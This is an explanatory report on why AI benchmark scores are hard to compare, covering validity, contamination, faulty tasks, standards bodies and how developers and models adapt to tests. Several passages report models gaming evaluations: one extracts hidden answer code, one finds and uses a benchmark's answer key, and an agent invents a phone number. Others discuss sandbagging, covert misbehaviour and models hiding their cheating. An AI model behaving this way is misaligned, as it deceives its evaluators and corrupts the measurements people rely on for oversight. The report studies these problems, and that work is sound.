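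### How to check whether a score fits its definition

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence about validity, including content, convergent and discriminant validity. Content validity is how well a test covers the concept it is meant to measure. Krakauer's five benchmarks all use text, so they are a poor fit for any definition of general intelligence that includes vision. Convergent validity is agreement with other accepted measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity requires a test to differ from measures of other things, and AI benchmarks do badly on this. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A coding score therefore doesn't predict other coding scores much better than it predicts scores in mathematics or science. The tests may all measure one general ability, or developers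 may have improved several abilities together.

Factors unrelated to the capability being tested can also weaken discriminant validity. On some mathematics benchmarks, models' results have varied with how often particular numbers appeared in their training data, which has nothing to do with reasoning.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something outside the test. Kearns hid one of the 19 tasks at a time and predicted the highest scores on it from abilities estimated on the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new method, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with model size alone, although the difference between the two ability-based methods was not statistically significant. The estimated abilities therefore help predict scores on new tasks, at least within a single collection, but this experiment does not show whether they also predict how well a model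 does a job.

Wallach and colleagues also ask about face validity (whether a measure looks reasonable), hypothesis validity (whether its results confirm what researchers already know about the concept) and consequential validity (what happens when people use it). They want these checks repeated whenever a test is used in a new setting, and they want stronger evidence for high-stakes uses.

A precise definition still isn't enough to make two figures comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues extend the four levels to the amount, the instances and the population as well as the concept. In their example, a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use. If it collects answers from testers trying to provoke them, it will greatly overestimate the rate, however carefully it has defined a stereotype. Likewise, two developers could agree on a definition of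 dangerous biological capability and get different results because one tested the model with virologists and the other with novices.

The framework helps readers find where two evaluations diverge. It does not determine which definition to use, and Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no guidance on how to do the measurement. In practice, it is closer to a standard for reports than to a standard unit or protocol.

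### Alternatives to a single scale

A capability profile keeps the scores for different abilities separate. Model A's profile is 90 and 50, and model B's is 70 and 68. If both developers use the same protocols, the models can still be compared on each ability, but there is no overall ranking unless one model leads on all of them. That becomes less likely as more abilities are added. If two models were equally likely to lead on each of five unrelated abilities, one of them would lead on all five only one time in 16. Profiles suit legal thresholds well, because a rule about cyberattacks can be applied using the cybersecurity score alone.

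Somebody still has to choose the abilities in the profile. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses three dimensions, but further analysis showed that two dimensions, or more than three, sometimes predicted results better. Since the data don't clearly favour one number, the people writing a standard for profiles would have to agree on which abilities to include.

NIST has moved further from a single measure. Its staff wrote in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), that they did not believe one meaningful metric could cover all of AI. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments, open for public comment until 6 October 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a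 trade publication, an organisation first states its objectives, then decides what to measure and how. It tests AI systems through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure.

The method's name recalls the decathlon, in which everyone competes in the same ten events under one scoring table, but the method lets each organisation choose its own tests. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the draft as a way to build evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A bank and a start-up could both follow the method correctly and rank A and B in opposite orders. Each result would be useful to the organisation that produced it, but outsiders could compare the two only where the organisations had chosen the same tests. The method therefore suits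 a customer deciding whether to use a model better than it suits a regulator comparing developers' claims.

Open-world evaluations give up even more comparability to get closer to real work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use the term for evaluations on long, messy, real-world tasks, in which testers study a few runs in detail. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store, which meant completing Apple's forms and passing its review as well as programming. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which would not show up in a pass-or-fail score. The run cost about $1,000. Building the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking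 whether Apple had finished its review.

This shows that an agent can publish an app, but not how reliably. An agent with a 5% chance of success could succeed on its first attempt. Likewise, a single failure by another agent wouldn't show that it was worse, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs than between agents. Results from different years are also hard to compare, because a later agent can find more help on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues consider these drawbacks acceptable because the precise specification that makes a benchmark repeatable also makes it easy to train for. Their advice to document human interventions, release logs and report costs would fit easily into a common reporting format, even though the tasks can't be standardised.

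A portfolio combines several of these approaches. Costa reviewed 56 sources and grouped them into 16 kinds of measurement, including training resources, reliability over repeated attempts, human preferences and field experiments, and found none that could replace the others as a single number. A portfolio can cover what any one measure misses, but readers have to combine the results themselves. Readers with different priorities will weight the results differently, so the choice of weights is still a problem, and there is no published formula that anyone can check.

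Gaps in the record make comparison harder. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, only 26 had a METR time horizon, and all 26 were closed models, so a reader could not use time horizons to compare an open-weight model with a closed one. The entries can also be less independent than they appear. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, and a flaw in its task set could affect all 52. To allow direct comparison, a required portfolio would need at least a small core of tests that every developer runs under the same protocol.

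### What a narrow standard can do without settling the concept

Some uses of a score don't require agreement about the underlying concept. A buyer can use Epoch AI's curves to turn an ECI value into expected benchmark scores without deciding whether the index measures intelligence. If two developers report the share of the same 500 faults that their models repair under one protocol, a reader can compare the figures without a theory of coding skill. The standard is a convention that works as long as everyone follows it.

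A score's name should describe only what the test measures. Krakauer writes that Ilić and Gignac call their finding "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks supported a claim about achievement better than one about intelligence. A standard could likewise require the name "score on fault-repair set, version 2" and forbid developers from shortening it to "coding ability".

A looser version of this argument is that current tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues answer that this is no longer sufficient as companies put AI systems into more and more real-world settings. Their objection is strongest where a score replaces a judgement about safety. People who define dangerous biological capability differently could still agree that a model scoring above 90% on a virology exam should be examined more closely, but they could not safely agree that a lower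 score clears a model. In the earlier example, the model that doubled a novice's chance of success scored 80%, so it would not be examined further.

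## What happens when developers and models adapt to a required test?

A narrow score such as "share of these 500 faults repaired" works as a convention only while it still tracks the ability to repair code. Once sales or legal duties depend on the score, developers have a reason to work on the number itself. Suppose model A still scores 84% on its coding test, but the figure no longer reflects how well A programs. There are four possible explanations:

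- A's training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem known as contamination.
- A's developer trained it on tasks made to resemble the test.
- A earned some marks through a shortcut instead of repairing the code.
- A recognised the test and behaved differently from the way it behaves with customers.

Contamination, test-specific training and shortcuts usually raise a score. Recognising a test can move it in either direction.

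### Contamination and faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from public open-source projects, whose code and release notes are commonly used to train language models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a snippet of the description. OpenAI published examples but not how often each model recalled a task, so readers can't correct any model's score for this recall.

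Faulty tasks would also distort scores, even if no model had ever seen the test. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail missing from the description, such as the name of a new function, so a correct repair using another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

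The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model found hard. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty. Picking hard tasks also helped the audit find tests that reject good repairs, but not tests that accept bad ones, since a model would pass those easily.

Contamination can hide these faults. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the unstated function name and pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included that detail from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

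### The replacement, and a mathematics test with wrong answers

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark also. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. In one review, AI agents assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. In another, five human engineers assessed each task, and 249 were judged broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

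If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could have scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests miss parts of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Apart from those tasks, nearly a quarter of the benchmark is broken in other ways, so models probably guessed some missing requirements or already knew them. They may also have found some answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

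FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had many faults even though nearly all its problems are unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update on 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, leaving 338.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | What the reviewers examined | Faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 (16.4% of the set) |
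| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 731 | 286 tasks flagged by a filter | 200 or 249 (27.4% or 34.1% of the set) |
| FrontierMath | 350 | The whole set, with AI help | 147 (42% of the set) |

After the FrontierMath correction, models scored higher across the board but ranked in a similar order, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such errors therefore affect thresholds more than rankings. If a law had set its threshold at a fixed percentage on the old version, some models could have crossed it in June without changing. Test maintainers can also correct a faulty problem and keep using it, whereas they need to replace a leaked one.

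### Training aimed at the test

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a precisely specified benchmark is easy to train for, because reinforcement learning needs the same things a benchmark does: a task, a place to attempt it and an automatic way to mark the result. Some software platforms now support both testing and training. A developer can write thousands of practice tasks in the style of a test without copying any of its questions, so searching the training data for leaked questions would find nothing.

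Adapting a model to a required test isn't necessarily dishonest, and it may improve real ability. It becomes misleading when the model improves only at the test's format. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice medical exam, where a model scores higher if it always guesses. In a clinic, a confident guess can be worse than no answer.

Testers can look for the problem by writing new tasks to the same design. Suppose A falls from 84% to 70% on the new set, while B falls only from 81% to 79%. A's extra loss of 12 points suggests that its old score relied on familiarity with the test, because harder tasks alone should have lowered both scores by a similar amount. The comparison can't show whether the cause was contamination or test-specific training, but either way a buyer learns that B performs better on unfamiliar tasks.

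A legal requirement would make this kind of training more attractive, because every developer would know which test mattered most. The requirement could also narrow what the test covers. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated marking can favour whatever a machine can easily score over the ability testers want to measure.

### One model with three time horizons

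In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts:

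| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given, and far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

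The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the last.

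The choice also affects how Sol ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. If a regulator set a threshold at 16 hours, Sol's central estimate would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under both alternatives.

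Counting cheating as failure measures what a model achieves within the rules, though the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the shortcut had been closed. Counting it as success measures what the model can achieve by any means the test doesn't block, but mixes programming skill with skill at finding flaws in the test. Neither rule is correct for every purpose, so a standard has to fix one before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer can advertise the longer horizon and give a regulator the shorter one.

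The standard also has to define cheating and specify how testers should look for it. Under METR's usual rule, undetected cheating counts as success, so a careless tester would report a longer horizon than a careful one. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the protocol needs to include them too.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. Because the outside measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that Sol's developer, OpenAI, had shared.

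### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models from the same company, the newest did best.

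Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted. Anthropic looked for unprompted recognition using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written explanations. It found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

Recognising a test affects a model's score only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour. It also describes how Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of a question that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found and used the answer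 key. This was not contamination, because the model obtained the answers during the test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested.

Much of this evidence concerns how well models behave rather than how capable they are. For capability claims, the main concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't measure sandbagging, and its method assumes that the models answered honestly.

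Repeating a test cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently when the setting looks like a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always succeeds when the setting looks like a test and always fails when it looks like ordinary use, while the other succeeds half the time in both. If the tester mixes the two settings equally and publishes only the average, both models score 50%, however many runs the tester adds. The tester has to report each setting separately to tell the models apart.

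Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as a model's score in an obvious test minus its score on the same tasks in a realistic setting. If a model scores 60% in the test and 85% in the realistic setting, the differential is −25 points. A regulator who saw only the test score would not see that the model exceeded an 80% threshold. The method requires a convincing imitation of ordinary use, but some tasks appear only in tests.

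Measuring whether models recognize a test would also need a common protocol. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in how test-like records of real use seemed came from which model had produced them, and that this could change the models' ranking. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured.

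### Why a threshold rewards low scores

Developers have a reason to advertise their highest defensible score, but also a reason to report a low score to regulators if crossing a legal threshold brings extra duties. If a developer had two honest results as far apart as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, it could advertise the higher one and file the lower one with the regulator.

A developer can lower its model's score by putting less effort into prompts and tools, and a regulator would find it hard to tell a half-hearted test from a weak model. More seriously, a developer could train the model to do badly on the regulated test, much as some carmakers designed vehicles to pollute less during emissions tests. A small incentive to score low already exists, since low scores could help a developer contest its model's classification under the EU's AI Act.

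A rule could count the highest score a developer has obtained or published towards the threshold. This would stop the developer from advertising one score and filing another. It would also give the developer a reason not to look for a higher score before release, so the rule would need to require a minimum level of elicitation or an outside team with the time and access to look for one.

### What the defences cost

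Keeping test questions private makes contamination less likely. A blind test also withholds the questions from the developer, and NIST has a programme of this kind. But a private test can become known through use, because a developer could record the questions sent to a model on its servers unless a contract or technical safeguard prevents it. Secrecy also does little to stop developers from training models on similar tasks, and a model may still recognise a hidden test from its style.

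The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and 42% of its problems were corrected 19 months later. Only twelve of the problems are now public, so outside mathematicians could not have found most of the errors. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were easier to examine, but also easier to copy. A classified US benchmark for cyber ability is the extreme case of this trade-off.

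Secrecy also depends on who owns the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 problems. OpenAI can see their solutions, except for those to a planned set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Other developers have no such access, and Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

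Withheld problems offer a partial check on whether this access helps. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them withheld. The model therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had, the opposite of the pattern an unfair advantage would produce. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the comparison assumes that the two groups were equally hard.

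Replacing a test regularly limits how long a leaked or over-practised version can mislead, but scores on the new test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Running older models on the new test can link the two sets of scores, but only while those models are still available. Replacements can also be rushed, as OpenAI's withdrawn recommendation shows. A standards body could publish each set of questions when it retires the set, which would let outsiders check past scores, but too late to affect the release decisions that relied on those scores.

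Transcript review, in which people or other models read the record of what a model did, is the main defence against shortcuts. Without it, METR could have reported a horizon of over 270 hours. Kapoor and colleagues warn that records of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and that no single review is sure to find everything important. Reviewers can also disagree, as OpenAI's agents and engineers did over SWE-bench Pro. To review well, they need access to the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR for Sol. Publishing the transcripts of a private test would expose its questions.

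Penalising every detected shortcut also creates a risk that developers will train models until their shortcuts are only harder to detect. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

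Version numbers are the easiest defence to adopt, but they solve the least. Readers can see that two scores came from different tests, but not how to convert one into the other. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon suite in January, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. If all the updates were to existing tasks, only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new version, or 45%, were unchanged. A law that names a version gives developers a fixed target, but it also keeps that version's errors in force until someone amends the law. A law that refers to "the latest version" avoids this, but lets the test's maintainers change the legal threshold whenever they change the tasks.

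## Who sets AI measurement standards, and how far have they got?

A law that names a version of a test depends on someone to write, maintain and eventually replace that test. Government institutes, formal standards organisations and industry groups have started this work for AI. Most of what they have published about testing advanced models is voluntary guidance.

A voluntary consensus standard carries more weight, because interested parties negotiate it under a standards organisation's rules, but companies still choose whether to use it. Both kinds of document become binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a "harmonised" standard. Once the EU lists that standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements the standard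 covers.

### How a formal standard is made

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), members first vote on whether to start a project. Experts then write a draft, and a committee collects comments and revises the text until it reaches consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points. National standards bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews each published standard at least every five years.

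NIST is trying to shorten the early stages for AI with what it calls "zero drafts". It asks the public which topics need a standard, publishes a concept paper, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. It then submits the draft to a standards organisation, whose members will probably change it again. The pilot covers two topics, the public documentation of models and datasets, and AI testing in general. The testing draft will offer a framework without prescribing specific methods, and NIST intends it to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. (The IEC is ISO's counterpart for electrical technology.)

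### What NIST AI 800-2 asks of evaluators

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is guidance outside the zero-draft pilot. CAISI, NIST's AI office, released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or test AI systems, and describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

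Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft's practices one by one, from the start of an evaluation to the end. Under the draft, evaluators should first define their objective and choose benchmarks that suit it. They should then design a protocol, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they should estimate the uncertainty, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. Four principles guide the protocol: comparability, resemblance to real use, cost control and getting good performance from the model.

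For the invented models A and B, the draft would improve how scores are reported more than how comparable they are. A's developer would have to disclose that its 84% allowed two tries per task, and could not present the figure as proof that A is better at programming. But the draft lets evaluators choose the number of trials by weighing cost against uncertainty, so B's developer could follow the same guidance, allow one try and publish 81%. Readers would learn that the scores were measured differently, but would still have no comparable scores for the two models.

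The Princeton researchers want NIST to add the reliability of AI agents as an objective. This includes whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with reworded instructions, can predict when it is likely to fail and avoids severe mistakes. If two agents each average 70% on 100 tasks, one might solve the same 70 tasks on every run. The other might have a 70% chance of solving each task, so over five runs it would solve only about 17 tasks every time (0.7⁵ = 0.168). A customer could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

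The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Their method runs each task five times, which costs about five times as much as a single run, but NIST presents automated benchmarks as especially useful to organisations short of time and money.

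Another objection concerns what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance's (NFHA's) *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 18 civil society groups signed, describes an evaluation in which NFHA checked language models that recommend homes for racial steering, the practice of directing buyers of different races to different neighbourhoods. NFHA concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure, because a well-run test can still miss discrimination if nobody sets out to measure it. The groups want NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment.

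NFHA also found practical problems that any common protocol would face. Staff who read the raw data caught invented content and broken prompts that automated scoring had missed. A supplier can also retire the model that marks the answers. Testers could then no longer use that model to follow the international network's rule that scoring should always match, so a protocol that relies on a model for marking needs a tested replacement.

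The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses using evaluation results in certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. If insurers based premiums on these results, companies could have a financial reason to follow voluntary guidance without a new law.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The international network's July 2026 guidance still links to the initial draft. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November it opened another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft is about uplift, the extent to which AI improves what a person can do.

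### What the international network has agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although its developers make several of the models that CAISI compares with American ones. Members also bring national aims to the work. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

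The members' first list of agreed points, published in February 2026, covers good practice but sets no test or passing score. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed that evaluators should state their objective in advance, describe each evaluation separately and give enough detail for others to repeat it. They also agreed that evaluators should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures in their tests. They left open which measures to prioritise on a limited budget and how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities.

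The July guidance turned some of these principles into instructions for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test developers' models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to keep full logs, label each version of an evaluation and check automated graders against human judgements on a sample of answers. It also advises them to record whether a model's safeguards were switched on. A model that refuses 20 of 100 virology questions and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly scores 72% if refusals count as errors, but 90% if they are excluded. Its score might be different again with safeguards off.

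The guidance leaves out much of what the public wants to know about advanced models. It covers automated tests that already exist, and excludes:

- agent tests;
- human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI;
- expert assessments of whether a system works at a professional level;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to defeat its safeguards;
- open-world evaluations;
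- the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results.

SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons all involve agent tests, so the guidance covers none of them directly. An equally important gap is that the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it, both get a result of 84% and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

The members have started to address some of these gaps. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three companion papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. France's institute advised evaluators with few resources to first identify which results would change a decision, and to begin with light tests. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for hazardous data and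 techniques for defeating safeguards. The network plans to address agents next.

Joint tests can show whether testers who follow the same guidance get the same results. In the network's first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 2025 exercise ran agents on tasks involving fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks, and the participants focused on methodological problems instead of comparing models.

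A stricter exercise would repeat Regnault's comparison with laboratories instead of thermometers. If two institutes run the same model on the same 500 tasks and report 60% and 70%, the gap must come from variation between runs or a difference in procedure, and the institutes can look for the cause by exchanging logs. Large gaps would make a regulatory threshold hard to enforce, because the same model could pass at one institute and fail at another.

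### Hidden tests run by NIST

NIST provides a common protocol through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), instead of advising others on their own protocols. Outside organisations contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment so developers can't train on the questions. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will use common data, metrics and scoring, and make the results public.

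AITE tests only a narrow range of capabilities so far. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it launched on 27 July 2026 with a focus on models that process images as well as text. The first three tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video. NIST (2026) reports that the programme began with results from a single model, so it could not yet compare models at launch. NIST aims to have hundreds of tasks eventually, but gives no dates for the four phases of growth.

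NIST warns against expecting performance on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. A model that reads quantum-dot images well may be no better than its rivals at reading medical scans. NIST says some generalisation might become possible once AITE has many more datasets. It also says a published result is not an endorsement.

The programme's rules limit its use before a release. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a developer could be left waiting past its planned release date. For models that do take part, the public results will name the dataset, task and metric and include a measure of uncertainty, which is more than many launch announcements provide.

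### Formal standards bodies and industry groups

ISO and the IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. A 2025 document in its series on AI testing adapts established software-testing methods to AI systems. It can help a company organise its tests, but it does not set common tasks or a common scale for general-purpose models.

In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work on AI through a committee, JTC 21. The European Commission's original request covered high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. Even if finished, those standards would not make two developers' claims about general-purpose models comparable. For such models, the EU relies on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal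 validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (the result can be repeated). Two evaluations can meet all three requirements while using different tasks.

Industry groups can move faster. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and it publishes technical reports on how its members assess advanced models. Competitors can use the forum to agree on methods, but its members are also the companies whose claims need checking.

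MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, has more experience running shared tests. Its MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. In the "closed" division, entrants use the same reference model under strict rules, while the "open" division lets them change the model. The two divisions resemble ARC Prize's two harnesses, but MLPerf compares hardware and software, so it can hold the model constant.

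MLCommons also publishes AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers to a set of prompts, some of which are kept hidden. Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference models. The same rate of unsafe answers could therefore earn a lower grade if MLCommons adopted safer reference models. AILuminate measures behaviour instead of capability, but it shows that rival companies will accept a common scale when an outside body maintains it.

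### What a common report would let readers compare

The least intrusive option is for developers to keep their own tests and agree only on what to disclose. NIST's zero draft on public documentation, released in July 2026, covers part of this. NIST says the draft lists fields that "should or could" appear in descriptions of models and datasets. If the number of attempts were only a field that developers could include, rather than should, A's developer could leave out the second try and still follow the standard.

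The international network agrees that report templates help, but AISI reports that participants in its discussions did not agree on how flexible the templates should be. A rigid template puts each fact in the same place in every report, but it fits unusual tests badly, and evaluators may fill the irrelevant fields with uninformative text.

STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids some of this problem by starting with only tests of chemical and biological capability. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, how they built and marked it, which version of the model they used and how they elicited the model's abilities. They should also report the results with their uncertainty, compare them with human performance where possible and explain how the results affected their conclusions. STREAM comes with a three-page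 template, but it does not specify which virology questions to ask or which score is too high.

Evaluation programs store results in different formats, so anyone who wants to combine them has to convert each one by hand. Every Eval Ever, from a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common computer-readable format for recording who ran a test, on which model and with which settings, and what the score means. It can also hold the result for each question.

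How much these formats help depends on how two evaluations differ and on whether the developers publish detailed results:

| Difference between two evaluations | What a reader can do with full reports |
|---|---|
| Only the model differs | Compare the scores directly |
| One developer allows two tries and publishes the result of each | Recalculate both scores for one try |
| The developers mark answers by different rules and publish the answers | Mark both sets by one rule |
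| The developers use different harnesses | See the mismatch, but not correct for it |
| The developers use different tasks | Compare the models only through others that took both tests |

If the results for A and B were reported for each try, readers could compare first attempts and see that B is ahead. A summary that says "two tries" would alert readers to the problem but wouldn't let them make that comparison. Detailed results are therefore much more valuable than a description of the method, but they are harder to publish. The answers can reveal a private test's questions, and in chemistry or biology they can contain hazardous information, so the tests that matter most for safety will probably have the least complete public reports.

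### Standards take longer than benchmarks last

NIST says that people who want AI standards keep asking for speed, rigour and a wide range of expertise, which are especially hard to achieve together. Its own pilot illustrates the difficulty. The project's web page dates from March 2025, and the first full draft on documentation appeared 16 months later. NIST took comments on that draft until 16 September 2026, before a revision that may be the final one. Only then can a standards organisation begin its formal process. For the testing draft, NIST asked for comments on an outline by September 2025, and the project page still offered only an outline at the end of July 2026. (NIST published its TEVV-Athlon draft separately a week later.)

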